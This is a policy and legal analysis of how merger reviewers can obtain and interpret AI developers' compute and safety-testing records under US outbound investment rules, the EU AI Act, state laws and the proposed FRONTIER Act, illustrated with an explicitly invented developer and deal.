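The US also restricts investment in the other direction. Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has limited American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI, including companies in Hong Kong and Macau. The current rules come from the US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*. They sort AI investments into three groups, partly by the target's training compute:

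- **Banned:** the target develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The ban also covers systems meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, whatever their size.
- **Notifiable:** the target develops a model trained with more than 10^23 operations, or a smaller one for certain uses, such as cyber security or controlling robots. The investor may go ahead but must tell the Treasury within 30 days of closing.
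- **Free:** the target develops only smaller models, for other uses.

An American cloud company buying a controlling stake in a Chinese developer could close the deal and report it afterwards if the developer's largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, but the purchase would be illegal if the model took 2 × 10^25. A purchase is exempt if the buyer buys out all the owners from the restricted country and the target then no longer counts as a restricted company. This exemption may help explain why Meta stressed that Manus would have no Chinese owners or operations.

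According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), investors must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" and work out for themselves which group a deal falls into. An American company that has bought into a developer with Chinese ties should therefore have a compute figure on file, with a note of how it got the figure. A merger authority can demand these records like any other document, and they may contain more candid information than anything the developer has published.

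The penalty for failing to report an investment can exceed the investment itself. In July 2026 the Treasury fined a US company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). It was the program's first penalty, according to Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026).

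The compute thresholds may soon disappear. In December 2025 Congress gave the program a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which also extended it to countries including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Treasury must issue new rules by 13 March 2027, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Treasury published a proposal in October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The existing thresholds apply until a final rule takes effect, according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

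The proposal would ban covered investments in any restricted foreign company that develops an AI system, regardless of the system's size or purpose. It calls such systems "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 directed agencies to use that term in certain documents. According to Holland & Knight, the exception for investments of $50,000 or less covers only notifiable deals, so it would not exempt AI investments from the ban, although KSAT reported that the whole rule would apply only above that amount.

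The Treasury explains that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". This is also a reason not to rank developers by compute alone in a merger review. The Treasury's solution is to stop making the distinction, but a merger reviewer can't do that, because the size of the gap between a target and its rivals is often the main question in the case.

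The proposed definition of a developer would also include a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. An offshore company run mainly from China could count as Chinese. A business like Manus might be off limits to American investors even if it had moved to Singapore, unless its Chinese management had really gone.

The US outbound investment security program is small so far. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, for chips and AI together.

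### What AI laws make developers record

The outbound investment rules place the burden of compliance on the investor, while AI laws place it on the developer, even when no acquisition is planned. Of the AI laws, the EU's requires the most complete records.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities when they ask. The documentation must include the computing resources used in training, such as the number of operations, as well as the training time, how the developer tested the model, and the results. European Commission guidelines treat about 10^23 training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so nearly every company likely to be called a model developer should have such a file. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by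 then have until August 2027 to comply. Some open-source models are exempt.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. It must also test the model for systemic risks, including by trying to make it misbehave, and add a detailed account of the evaluations to its documentation. It must report serious incidents as well.

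The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code for the evaluation.

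A merger reviewer may find that the AI Office has never seen a developer's documentation. The developer has to notify the office that a model has crossed 10^25 operations, but it sends the documentation only on request. For most models, the only copies are probably with the developer and, if it is based outside the EU, with the representative it must appoint there.

The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. In March the invented developer refused to disclose the compute for any of its models. If its main model appeared on that list, the FTC would have good reason to think training it took more than 10^25 operations. The listing would not prove this, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

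**California's SB 53** has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally.

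**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

The state thresholds leave out many strong models. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Because a company is covered once it has trained a single model above the threshold, a leading laboratory would struggle to avoid these laws, but a smaller developer that gets good results from less compute could easily avoid them. If the invented developer's largest model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the company would have a full set of EU documentation but no duty to report anything to California or New York.

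Which training runs count towards each threshold is a separate difficulty, and it matters a good deal for models near the line.

A sale does not trigger the EU's two-week notice, which depends on compute, or California's reports, which follow releases and incidents. New York's amended act appears to require large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and to update it when ownership changes. Those filings would go to state officials who have no part in merger review, though a competition authority that knew about them could ask to see them.

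### The FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that has not become law, would create similar duties nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, and each level carries the duties of those below it:

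| Level | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published risk framework; yearly outside audit; statement of ownership |
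| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent body, with a report at least every six months |

A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates, so an acquisition could move it up a level. A developer that had spent $1.5 billion over three years would be "large" on its own. If a cloud company that had spent $15 billion bought it, the combined business would be "very large", and an outside body would have to assess the models.

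The ownership statement would come closest to an early warning for merger reviewers. A privately held developer would have to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and everyone who had held one in the previous five years. It would have to renew the statement every year, and also by the date of any change in a frontier model's ownership or any material change to the listed details.

If the developer in the hypothetical deal had trained a model large enough to be covered, it would have to file a new statement when all its shares were bought. It would probably have to file one for the licence-and-hire version too, because that version includes an 8% stake. The non-exclusive licence alone would probably not require one, since the developer would still own the model. Neither statement would have to mention the price or the 140 employees who had moved. The developer could file on closing day,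 so reviewers who relied on the statement would learn of the deal too late to examine it before it closed.

The bill would replace state requirements on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute, SB 315, as examples. Whether this change would help a merger reviewer depends partly on which agency has the case. Large developers would send redacted audit reports to the attorney general, whose department includes the Antitrust Division, but the bill does not list the FTC as a recipient. Incident reports would go to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would have to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know".

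In September, Obernolte hoped a larger package would get a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then take over the committee that handles it (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Trahan and two other Democrats sponsored the bill, so a new version is fairly likely, but it would almost certainly come too late to apply to the hypothetical deal, which is filed in March 2027.

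### Asking the parties for copies

A merger reviewer can most easily get any of these records by asking the parties, because the secrecy rules in these laws mainly bind officials. A developer that has prepared a file for the AI Office can give the same file to the FTC, and a foreign buyer can hand over its CFIUS notice. If a company declines, the reviewer can compel disclosure through a Second Request, a request by decision or a section 109 notice, provided the material bears on competition.

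Staff should name the records they want. The FTC's optional demand for whatever the companies give to foreign authorities is most useful for filings about the same merger. A developer could argue that the demand excludes a file it wrote for an AI regulator a year earlier, or one that no regulator has yet requested. A better demand would cover every version since a given date of the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for each general-purpose model, any notice to the Commission about systemic risk, and all correspondence about either. For deals with a Chinese connection, staff should also request the buyer's outbound investment inquiry.

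Copies are also useful because the developer wrote the documentation for another purpose, often before the deal was in prospect, and risked a fine if the contents were wrong. Nor can it easily claim that the figures would take months to assemble. It is harder to settle what goes into the test records and how far to trust them.

### What the other authority may share

Sometimes the reviewer will still want to ask the authority directly, perhaps to see its questions and the developer's replies. The law governing the authority determines how much it can share.

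CFIUS is not allowed to make a filing public. It can share information with other US agencies and allied governments where national security requires it, or with the parties' consent. A competition case is not a national security purpose. The Justice Department sits on the committee, but its Antitrust Division cannot freely use what the committee learns. Outbound investment notifications filed with the Treasury have similar protection.

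British officials who handle security reviews can disclose what they learn only for limited purposes, mostly related to national security, crime and legal proceedings. Information passes more easily to them from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which must help them when they ask. Disclosing the CMA's own files in ways the law does not allow is a criminal offence.

The AI Office and the officials who review mergers both belong to the European Commission, but they may not be free to use each other's files. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains under the act. EU law also generally restricts the use of information to the purpose for which an authority collected it. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use as evidence information that the banks had given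 the Commission for a different purpose, but could take it into account in deciding whether to open a case of their own. By the same reasoning, a fact known to the AI Office might prompt the merger team to send a request under the Merger Regulation and then rely on the answer.

The AI Act does provide one direct route for information to reach competition authorities. National market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on sale in their countries, must report each year to the Commission and to national competition authorities anything they find that may be of interest under EU competition law. These reports are unlikely to help with a particular merger, because they are annual and a first-phase review lasts 25 working days. They would also mostly leave out the training and testing records of a company like the invented developer, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose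 models. A national authority might still report that many suppliers in its country depend on the same model, which would be useful to know before a cloud company tried to buy the model's developer.

State officials in the US have more freedom to share some records. California may pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. An FTC reviewer could therefore ask the state whether the target had reported an incident, but the answer would not include compute figures.

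Merger authorities face similar restrictions when others ask them for information. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held, in *Lieberman v. FTC* and *Mattox v. FTC*, that the HSR Act's ban on publication barred the FTC from giving filings even to state attorneys general. The same protection covers answers to a Second Request. US staff therefore can't, on their own initiative, send a developer's compute records to the European Commission or to a CFIUS member for its own review. The EU Merger Regulation similarly lets the Commission use the information it obtains only for the case at hand.

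### Waivers

A **waiver** is a company's written consent for an authority to share that company's confidential information with another authority. Merger authorities use waivers routinely, and the FTC and the Justice Department publish a joint model waiver for cases that foreign competition authorities are also reviewing. Companies may refuse, but they often agree because they want compatible decisions and fewer overlapping questions.

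The standard waiver form names only competition authorities, so a reviewer in an AI case who wants to talk to the AI Office or a security reviewer needs a waiver drafted to include them. The form also covers only the signer's information, so if an outside laboratory tested the developer's model under a confidentiality agreement, the laboratory may have to consent as well. Waivers commonly exclude privileged documents. Without that exclusion, the Commission could give the FTC the in-house lawyer's memo about the failing safeguard.

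A developer has some reason to be cautious about a wider waiver. If merger staff can speak to an AI regulator, the regulator may learn of a problem in the merger papers that it would not otherwise have found. A narrow waiver, which lets the AI Office answer questions from merger staff but does not let merger staff share information in return, is easier to accept.

Suppose that on 24 May 2027 the hypothetical developer signs the standard waivers, so that the FTC, the Commission's merger team and the CMA can compare what they have. It declines to sign one for the AI Office. FTC staff then write to its lawyers to confirm that the Second Request covers the EU technical documentation for each of its models. The lawyers object that the files contain trade secrets, the FTC replies that the HSR Act keeps them confidential, and the developer delivers them on 18 June. FTC staff now have a compute figure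 for each released model, as reported by the developer. But without a waiver for the AI Office, they can't ask it whether it has seen the same files.

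## Asking about training compute

The EU documentation that the hypothetical developer delivered on 18 June 2027 gives the training compute of its main model as 8.0 × 10^25 operations. The developer made this estimate in good faith, but it leaves out nearly a quarter of the compute behind the model. FTC staff can find the gap only by asking which training runs the figure covers and how the developer calculated it. They also have to decide what the figure would prove about competition. All numbers for the two companies in this section are invented.

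### What the figure can show

Compute figures are most useful for comparing what companies can afford. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The invented developer spent $600 million on chips in all of 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's spending in that quarter alone. Both totals include the cost of serving customers, so they reflect the size of the business as well as its training effort.

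The figure also helps estimate the cost of entry. Suppose the developer pays $2.50 per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) and used 46 million chip-hours to train its main model, for a total of $115 million. A newcomer would have to spend more, because researchers find methods that work by trying many that don't. If the developer used another 74 million chip-hours on experiments and failed runs, the cost of reaching its position rises to about $300 million, before salaries.

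Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Under this model, a company with the same researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would improve its methods about 35% as fast. The exponents are borrowed assumptions, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but the model still gives a good reason to ask about experimental runs.

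Entry is much cheaper for a company content to stay behind the leaders. In an older projection, the US think tank CNAS suggested that rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier, but it also expected the cost of training a model of any given ability to fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The reviewer therefore needs to know how capable a model the developer's customers want. Many companies could soon supply the banks if they would accept last year's best model, but far fewer could if the banks insist on the strongest one available.

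The reviewer needs chip-hours for each supplier to judge how much the developer depends on it, because a total in operations does not show who supplied the chips. If the cloud company provided 95% of them, the reviewer then needs to know whether any other cloud could offer 20,000 connected chips for two months. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so other companies held most of it. But capacity scattered over many small sites, or already promised to other customers, would not help the developer with one large run.

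### Why more compute may not mean a better model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one numerical scale and estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Compute figures are therefore comparable only between models trained at about the same time.

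Kaplan adds that as research becomes more productive, a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one training run, according to an account of the article on a Chinese technology site, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, data generation and later stages of training use so much of it. The developer's total supply of chips is therefore a better guide to its prospects for a merger reviewer than the compute used to train any one model.

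Those later stages also make compute figures harder to compare. In **pre-training**, usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict text. In **reinforcement learning**, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Developers measure pre-training by the model's loss, a score for its errors in predicting text (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a reviewer who ranked these models by pre-training alone would have put it ahead of the higher-scoring o1. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 was a larger model and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's other progress between 2023 and late 2025 to the stages after pre-training.

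OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed loss as a common yardstick for developers, and a reviewer could ask for it alongside compute. But loss varies with the test text and with how the model splits text into pieces. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for it. A target that wants to look like a weak competitor has a reason to do this. Test scores of the finished model are safer, since a company can lower them only by making its product worse or by lying.

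Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it make many attempts at a problem or reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a system that needs 10^24 training operations instead of 10^26 because it does more computation each time someone uses it. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative. A developer that works this way needs many chips every day to maintain its product's quality, so its cloud supplier has more power over it than the training figure suggests.

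### Two ways to calculate training compute

Chip makers quote speed in operations per second, so a training total also depends on how many chips run and for how long. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips.

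The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models and lets developers choose between them. The hardware method uses this formula:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The invented developer pre-trained its main model on 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and achieved 35% of it:

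20,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The architecture method starts from the model itself. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces into which it splits text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The developer's model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens:

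6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The close match should reassure a reviewer only if the two results came from separate records. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture method's result by what the chips could have done at peak speed. If the developer got its 35% that way, the two methods would agree even if that result were wrong. Staff therefore need to ask how it measured utilisation.

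The short architecture formula does not cover the later stages, so staff need the hardware method for those. The developer's reinforcement learning used 15,000 of the same chips for 40 days at 25% utilisation, or about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Using existing models to write some of the training text took another 5 × 10^24.

### Which runs count

The EU guidelines and California's SB 53 both count compute beyond the final pre-training run, but they differ in what they include. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

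| Item | Operations | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that stays private | 5 × 10^24 | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not in the total | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not in the total | Need not count | Not mentioned |
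| Total without data generation | 9.9 × 10^25 | | |
| Total with data generation | 1.04 × 10^26 | | |

The model passes 10^26 only if data generation counts. That makes no difference in Europe, where the model crossed the lower threshold after about eight days of pre-training. In California it decides whether the law covers the developer, and the law does not mention data generation. The developer could argue that generating data is not part of a training run, and the state could answer that the run depended on it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for the compute threshold for large developers to drop to 10^25, which would make this dispute irrelevant.

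For a model without systemic risk, the EU guidelines count only the compute that directly updates its parameters, so they exclude data generation. They also exclude generating publicly accessible synthetic data. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines also explain how the developer could honestly report such a low figure. The developer made its estimate before the model was finished and allowed 7 × 10^24 for everything beyond pre-training, but those stages took more than four times as much. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For 8.0 × 10^25, the margin is 2.4 × 10^25, just enough to reach the true total. Developers must document their assumptions and uncertainties, so FTC staff should ask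 for those notes as well as the number.

Both sets of rules serve to decide which models need safety oversight, and a failed experiment adds nothing to a model's abilities. A merger reviewer has no reason to adopt either set unchanged, because a newcomer would have to pay for failed experiments too. The reviewer should therefore ask separately for the compute used in them.

### Why outside estimates have been too high

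Outsiders have to guess most of the inputs to these formulas. Utilisation is especially obscure, and Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* had estimates of it for only 22 models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan makes the same point as McCandlish, that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and adds that many of the 2026 models fell considerably below 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) pointed out on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning.

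In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had published an estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, tried to work out where it had gone wrong. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which most chips process about half as fast as the 8-bit numbers Nesov had assumed. Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation from 60–70% to about 40% and the model's active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. These changes halve the estimated hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

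Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, so it does not rule out every high estimate. *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, estimates that training the company's larger Mythos model took about 10^27 operations, assuming 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and three months of training. Nesov thinks Mythos may well be one of the models the statement does not cover.

In the hypothetical deal, a rival cloud provider might give the FTC its own estimate of the developer's compute. If the estimate were off by a factor of three or more, a developer in the middle of the industry would appear to be at the front or the back. Staff could use the estimate to decide what to ask, but should not rely on it to rank competitors.

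### A model request

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a list of facts that developers should report to governments, including the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, the hardware, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. These cover most of the inputs to both formulas. A merger reviewer also needs to know about suppliers, abandoned work and future capacity.

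FTC staff could have included the following wording in the Second Request of 3 May. It defines a "Covered Model" as any model that the company has released, trained or begun to train since 1 January 2025, including models known only by a code name.

1. **Runs covered.** For each Covered Model, list every run that changed its parameters or generated training data for it, with start and end dates. Identify any other model whose outputs or weights the company used. Submit the configuration file and training log for each run.
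2. **Chip-hours.** For each run, state the type and number of chips, the hours used, the number format, the peak speed in that format and the average utilisation. Explain how the company measured utilisation. Submit the records of the software that assigned chips to the run.
3. **Model and data size.** State the total parameters, the parameters active for each token and the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Submit the model's configuration file and the inventory of its training data.
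4. **Cloud invoices.** Submit each supplier's monthly invoices and usage reports since 1 January 2025. Divide the chip-hours among training, experiments, data generation and serving customers, and submit the internal reports that support the division.
5. **Failed and experimental runs.** List every run of more than 100,000 chip-hours that did not lead to a released model, with its purpose and the reason it ended. Give one yearly total for smaller runs. Submit the research team's experiment records and any reports explaining why it abandoned a run.
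6. **Current capacity.** State how many chips of each type the company can use now, by supplier and site, and the largest number it can connect for one run. Submit its reservations and latest capacity report. Update the answer within 30 days before certifying compliance.
7. **Future commitments.** List every contract, option or offer for future computing, with dates and quantities. Submit the agreements and the chip budgets that the board received.

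The update in the sixth request matters because capacity figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for a single data centre's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, the record would double again between the Second Request and the earliest closing date of 30 December.

The request covers chip types because a developer may not be able to switch easily from one to another. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a peak speed of 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers for Amazon's Trainium 2 chip, compared with 2 × 10^15 for an H100. A developer that needs 20,000 H100 chips would need about 31,000 Trainium 2 chips to match their peak speed, and would also have to adapt its software to them.

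The FTC should ask the cloud company the same questions, since it also trains models and the FTC needs to compare the two companies. Either company may object that it does not sort its chip-hours by purpose. Anthropic publishes how it allocates its compute, which shows that a developer can do this.

### How accurate answers can mislead

**Reporting only the final run.** If the developer reports only pre-training, it gives 7.3 × 10^25 and leaves out about 30% of the total. It could cite support for doing so. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, and about 14% in the largest case they knew. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. In the invented deal, later stages and data generation add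 43% to pre-training, so counting pre-training alone no longer works.

A developer could make a smaller omission of the same kind when reporting data generation. If it kept one sample in ten and counted only the computing used to generate those, it would report 5 × 10^23 operations instead of 5 × 10^24, and the total would fall back below 10^26.

**Models built from another model's outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one. Suppose the invented developer also sells a small model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, many of them generated by its main model. The architecture formula gives 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the main model's total. The EU guidelines allow the developer to leave out the compute used to train the main model.

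The small model's training compute can badly understate the cost of entry, because a newcomer would also need a strong model to learn from. It might build one or get permission to use another company's. If getting permission is realistic, entry is cheap. The reviewer therefore has to ask which model supplied the outputs used to train the small one, and on what terms.

If the developer multiplied its chips' peak speed by 60 days and ignored utilisation, it would report 2.1 × 10^26 operations for pre-training, nearly three times the real figure. A sale memorandum might well use that number because it makes the company look bigger to buyers, but the developer would have more reason to look small in its answers to the FTC.

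The word "utilisation" can cause the same error by accident. Common monitoring software reports the share of time a chip was doing any work, which can be 95% while the chip achieves 35% of its peak speed. Putting 95% into the hardware formula would give 2.0 × 10^26 operations.

Number formats can mislead in the same way. The H100's peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but the Commission's worked example uses 9.89 × 10^14, roughly the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers. The EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the format. If the invented developer had used H100s with 16-bit numbers at the same 35% utilisation, pre-training would have taken about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, half the stated figure, in the same number of chip-hours.

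Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. If the developer's figure of 400 billion parameters were a total, and only one-eighth of them were active on each token, the architecture formula would give 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A reviewer who used the total would get 7.2 × 10^25, which is eight times too high.

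## Asking about safety testing

The EU documentation that the fictional developer handed over on 18 June 2027 includes a summary of its safety tests on its main model. FTC staff also want the underlying records, including failed tests and the documents executives relied on when they approved the release. The developer's lawyers object that the FTC reviews mergers to protect competition, and that whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a matter for other officials. The objection has some force, because a Second Request covers only material relevant to the deal. All facts about the two companies in this section are invented.

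### Whether safety is relevant to merger law

The main argument for asking is that safety is part of a product's quality, and a merger can hurt customers by removing the pressure to keep quality up, even if prices stay the same. The US agencies first mentioned competition on "product quality, service or innovation" in their 1992 merger guidelines but gave no method for analysing it, according to *Non-Price Effects in Mergers* (Sayyed, 2024). If banks did choose the invented developer for its safeguards, as the sale memorandum says, the cloud company has had to improve its own safeguards to win them, and would have less reason to do so once it owned the developer.

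Authorities have applied this argument mostly to privacy. In 2007 the FTC cleared Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick over the objections of privacy groups. It said it had no authority to impose conditions on privacy grounds alone, but it examined whether the deal would weaken competition on privacy and found too little evidence that it would. In 2014 the European Commission said that concerns about Facebook combining its data with WhatsApp's fell under data protection law. In 2016 it found that professional social networks compete on privacy. It feared that Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn could marginalize Xing, a German rival that gave users more protection, and cleared the deal only after Microsoft made commitments.

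The FTC has also considered physical safety when reviewing a merger. In 2019 it ordered the prosthetics maker Otto Bock to undo its purchase of a rival after finding that microprocessor-controlled knees formed a separate market, based partly on evidence that people fall less often with them than with mechanical knees.

Privacy and safety mattered in these cases if customers used them to choose between suppliers. A bank that asks whether a model might leak account data is clearly doing so. A test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons is relevant to competition only if a customer such as a government asks about it, or if a bad result would delay the model's release and so make the developer a weaker competitor.

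A second argument is that testing is a cost of entry. Suppose the developer employs 18 safety testers at $500,000 each and uses 2 million chip-hours a year on tests, at $2.50 an hour. That comes to $14 million a year, less than 5% of the roughly $300 million a newcomer would need to reach the developer's position. The cost of testing is therefore a minor barrier in this deal. The time needed to build a track record may be a larger one, if banks refuse to buy from a supplier without two years of incident records.

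The rules can also become a barrier to entry. In September 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that AI companies seeking new regulations were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and named no company. A reviewer who shares his suspicion has a reason to ask the incumbents, who hold the figures, what testing costs.

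The argument for asking is strongest when the companies raise safety themselves. The cloud company may say that its larger safety team would make the developer's models safer. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies credit a claimed benefit only if it depends on the merger, staff can verify it, and it prevents a loss of competition. *Procompetitive Effects of Mergers in the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024) argues that the agencies seem to treat quality improvements differently from cost savings, so it is hard to predict how much weight they would give a safety gain.

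Courts have been sceptical of such claims. When an Idaho hospital group bought a doctors' practice, the trial judge accepted that the group wanted to improve patient care but still ordered it to sell the practice. The appeals court agreed in 2015, holding that better service does not excuse a merger that lessens competition.

The cloud company would also have to show that it could not get the same safety gain by cooperating with the developer. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic's chief executive had called for one. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from joint testing even when the testing is clearly beneficial.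 Lawyers still disagree about how much cooperation the law allows, a question debated in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). But an agreement to share test results would probably carry less legal risk than a $5 billion merger.

### The case against asking

Opponents say that a merger authority's only job is to protect competition. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, accepts that some concerns about AI safety and privacy overlap with competition, but says that others are best left to their own statutes and regulators. An authority that can delay a deal could also abuse that power to extract safety promises that no legislature has required.

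The link to competition limits that danger. In the US, the agency must persuade a judge to block a deal, and a judge would give little weight to a test result that no customer cared about. Staff should request a safety record only if they can say how it bears on quality, entry or a claimed benefit.

A better objection is that economists and antitrust lawyers lack the expertise to easily tell a good test of a model's safeguards from a bad one. The FTC has long reviewed drug mergers without deciding whether the drugs are safe, but it can rely on the Food and Drug Administration for that, and no US agency approves AI models before release. Staff would have to hire technical experts and, in most cases, consider only how customers and rival developers interpret the results.

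In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a competition authority may examine whether a company breaks data protection rules if it needs to do so to decide a competition case. The authority must consult the data protection regulators and cannot contradict their decisions. The case concerned abuse of a dominant position, but the same approach would suit a merger. The reviewer would ask what a safety finding means for competition and leave the finding itself to the AI regulator.

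The two sides also disagree about whether competition makes AI safer. The Bloomberg Law opinion article *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* says more competition would create safer and better AI, and Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that competition and safety should not exclude each other. But Felstead warns that commercial pressure could set off a race to the bottom on safety. On that view, a merger that removed a rival might improve safety.

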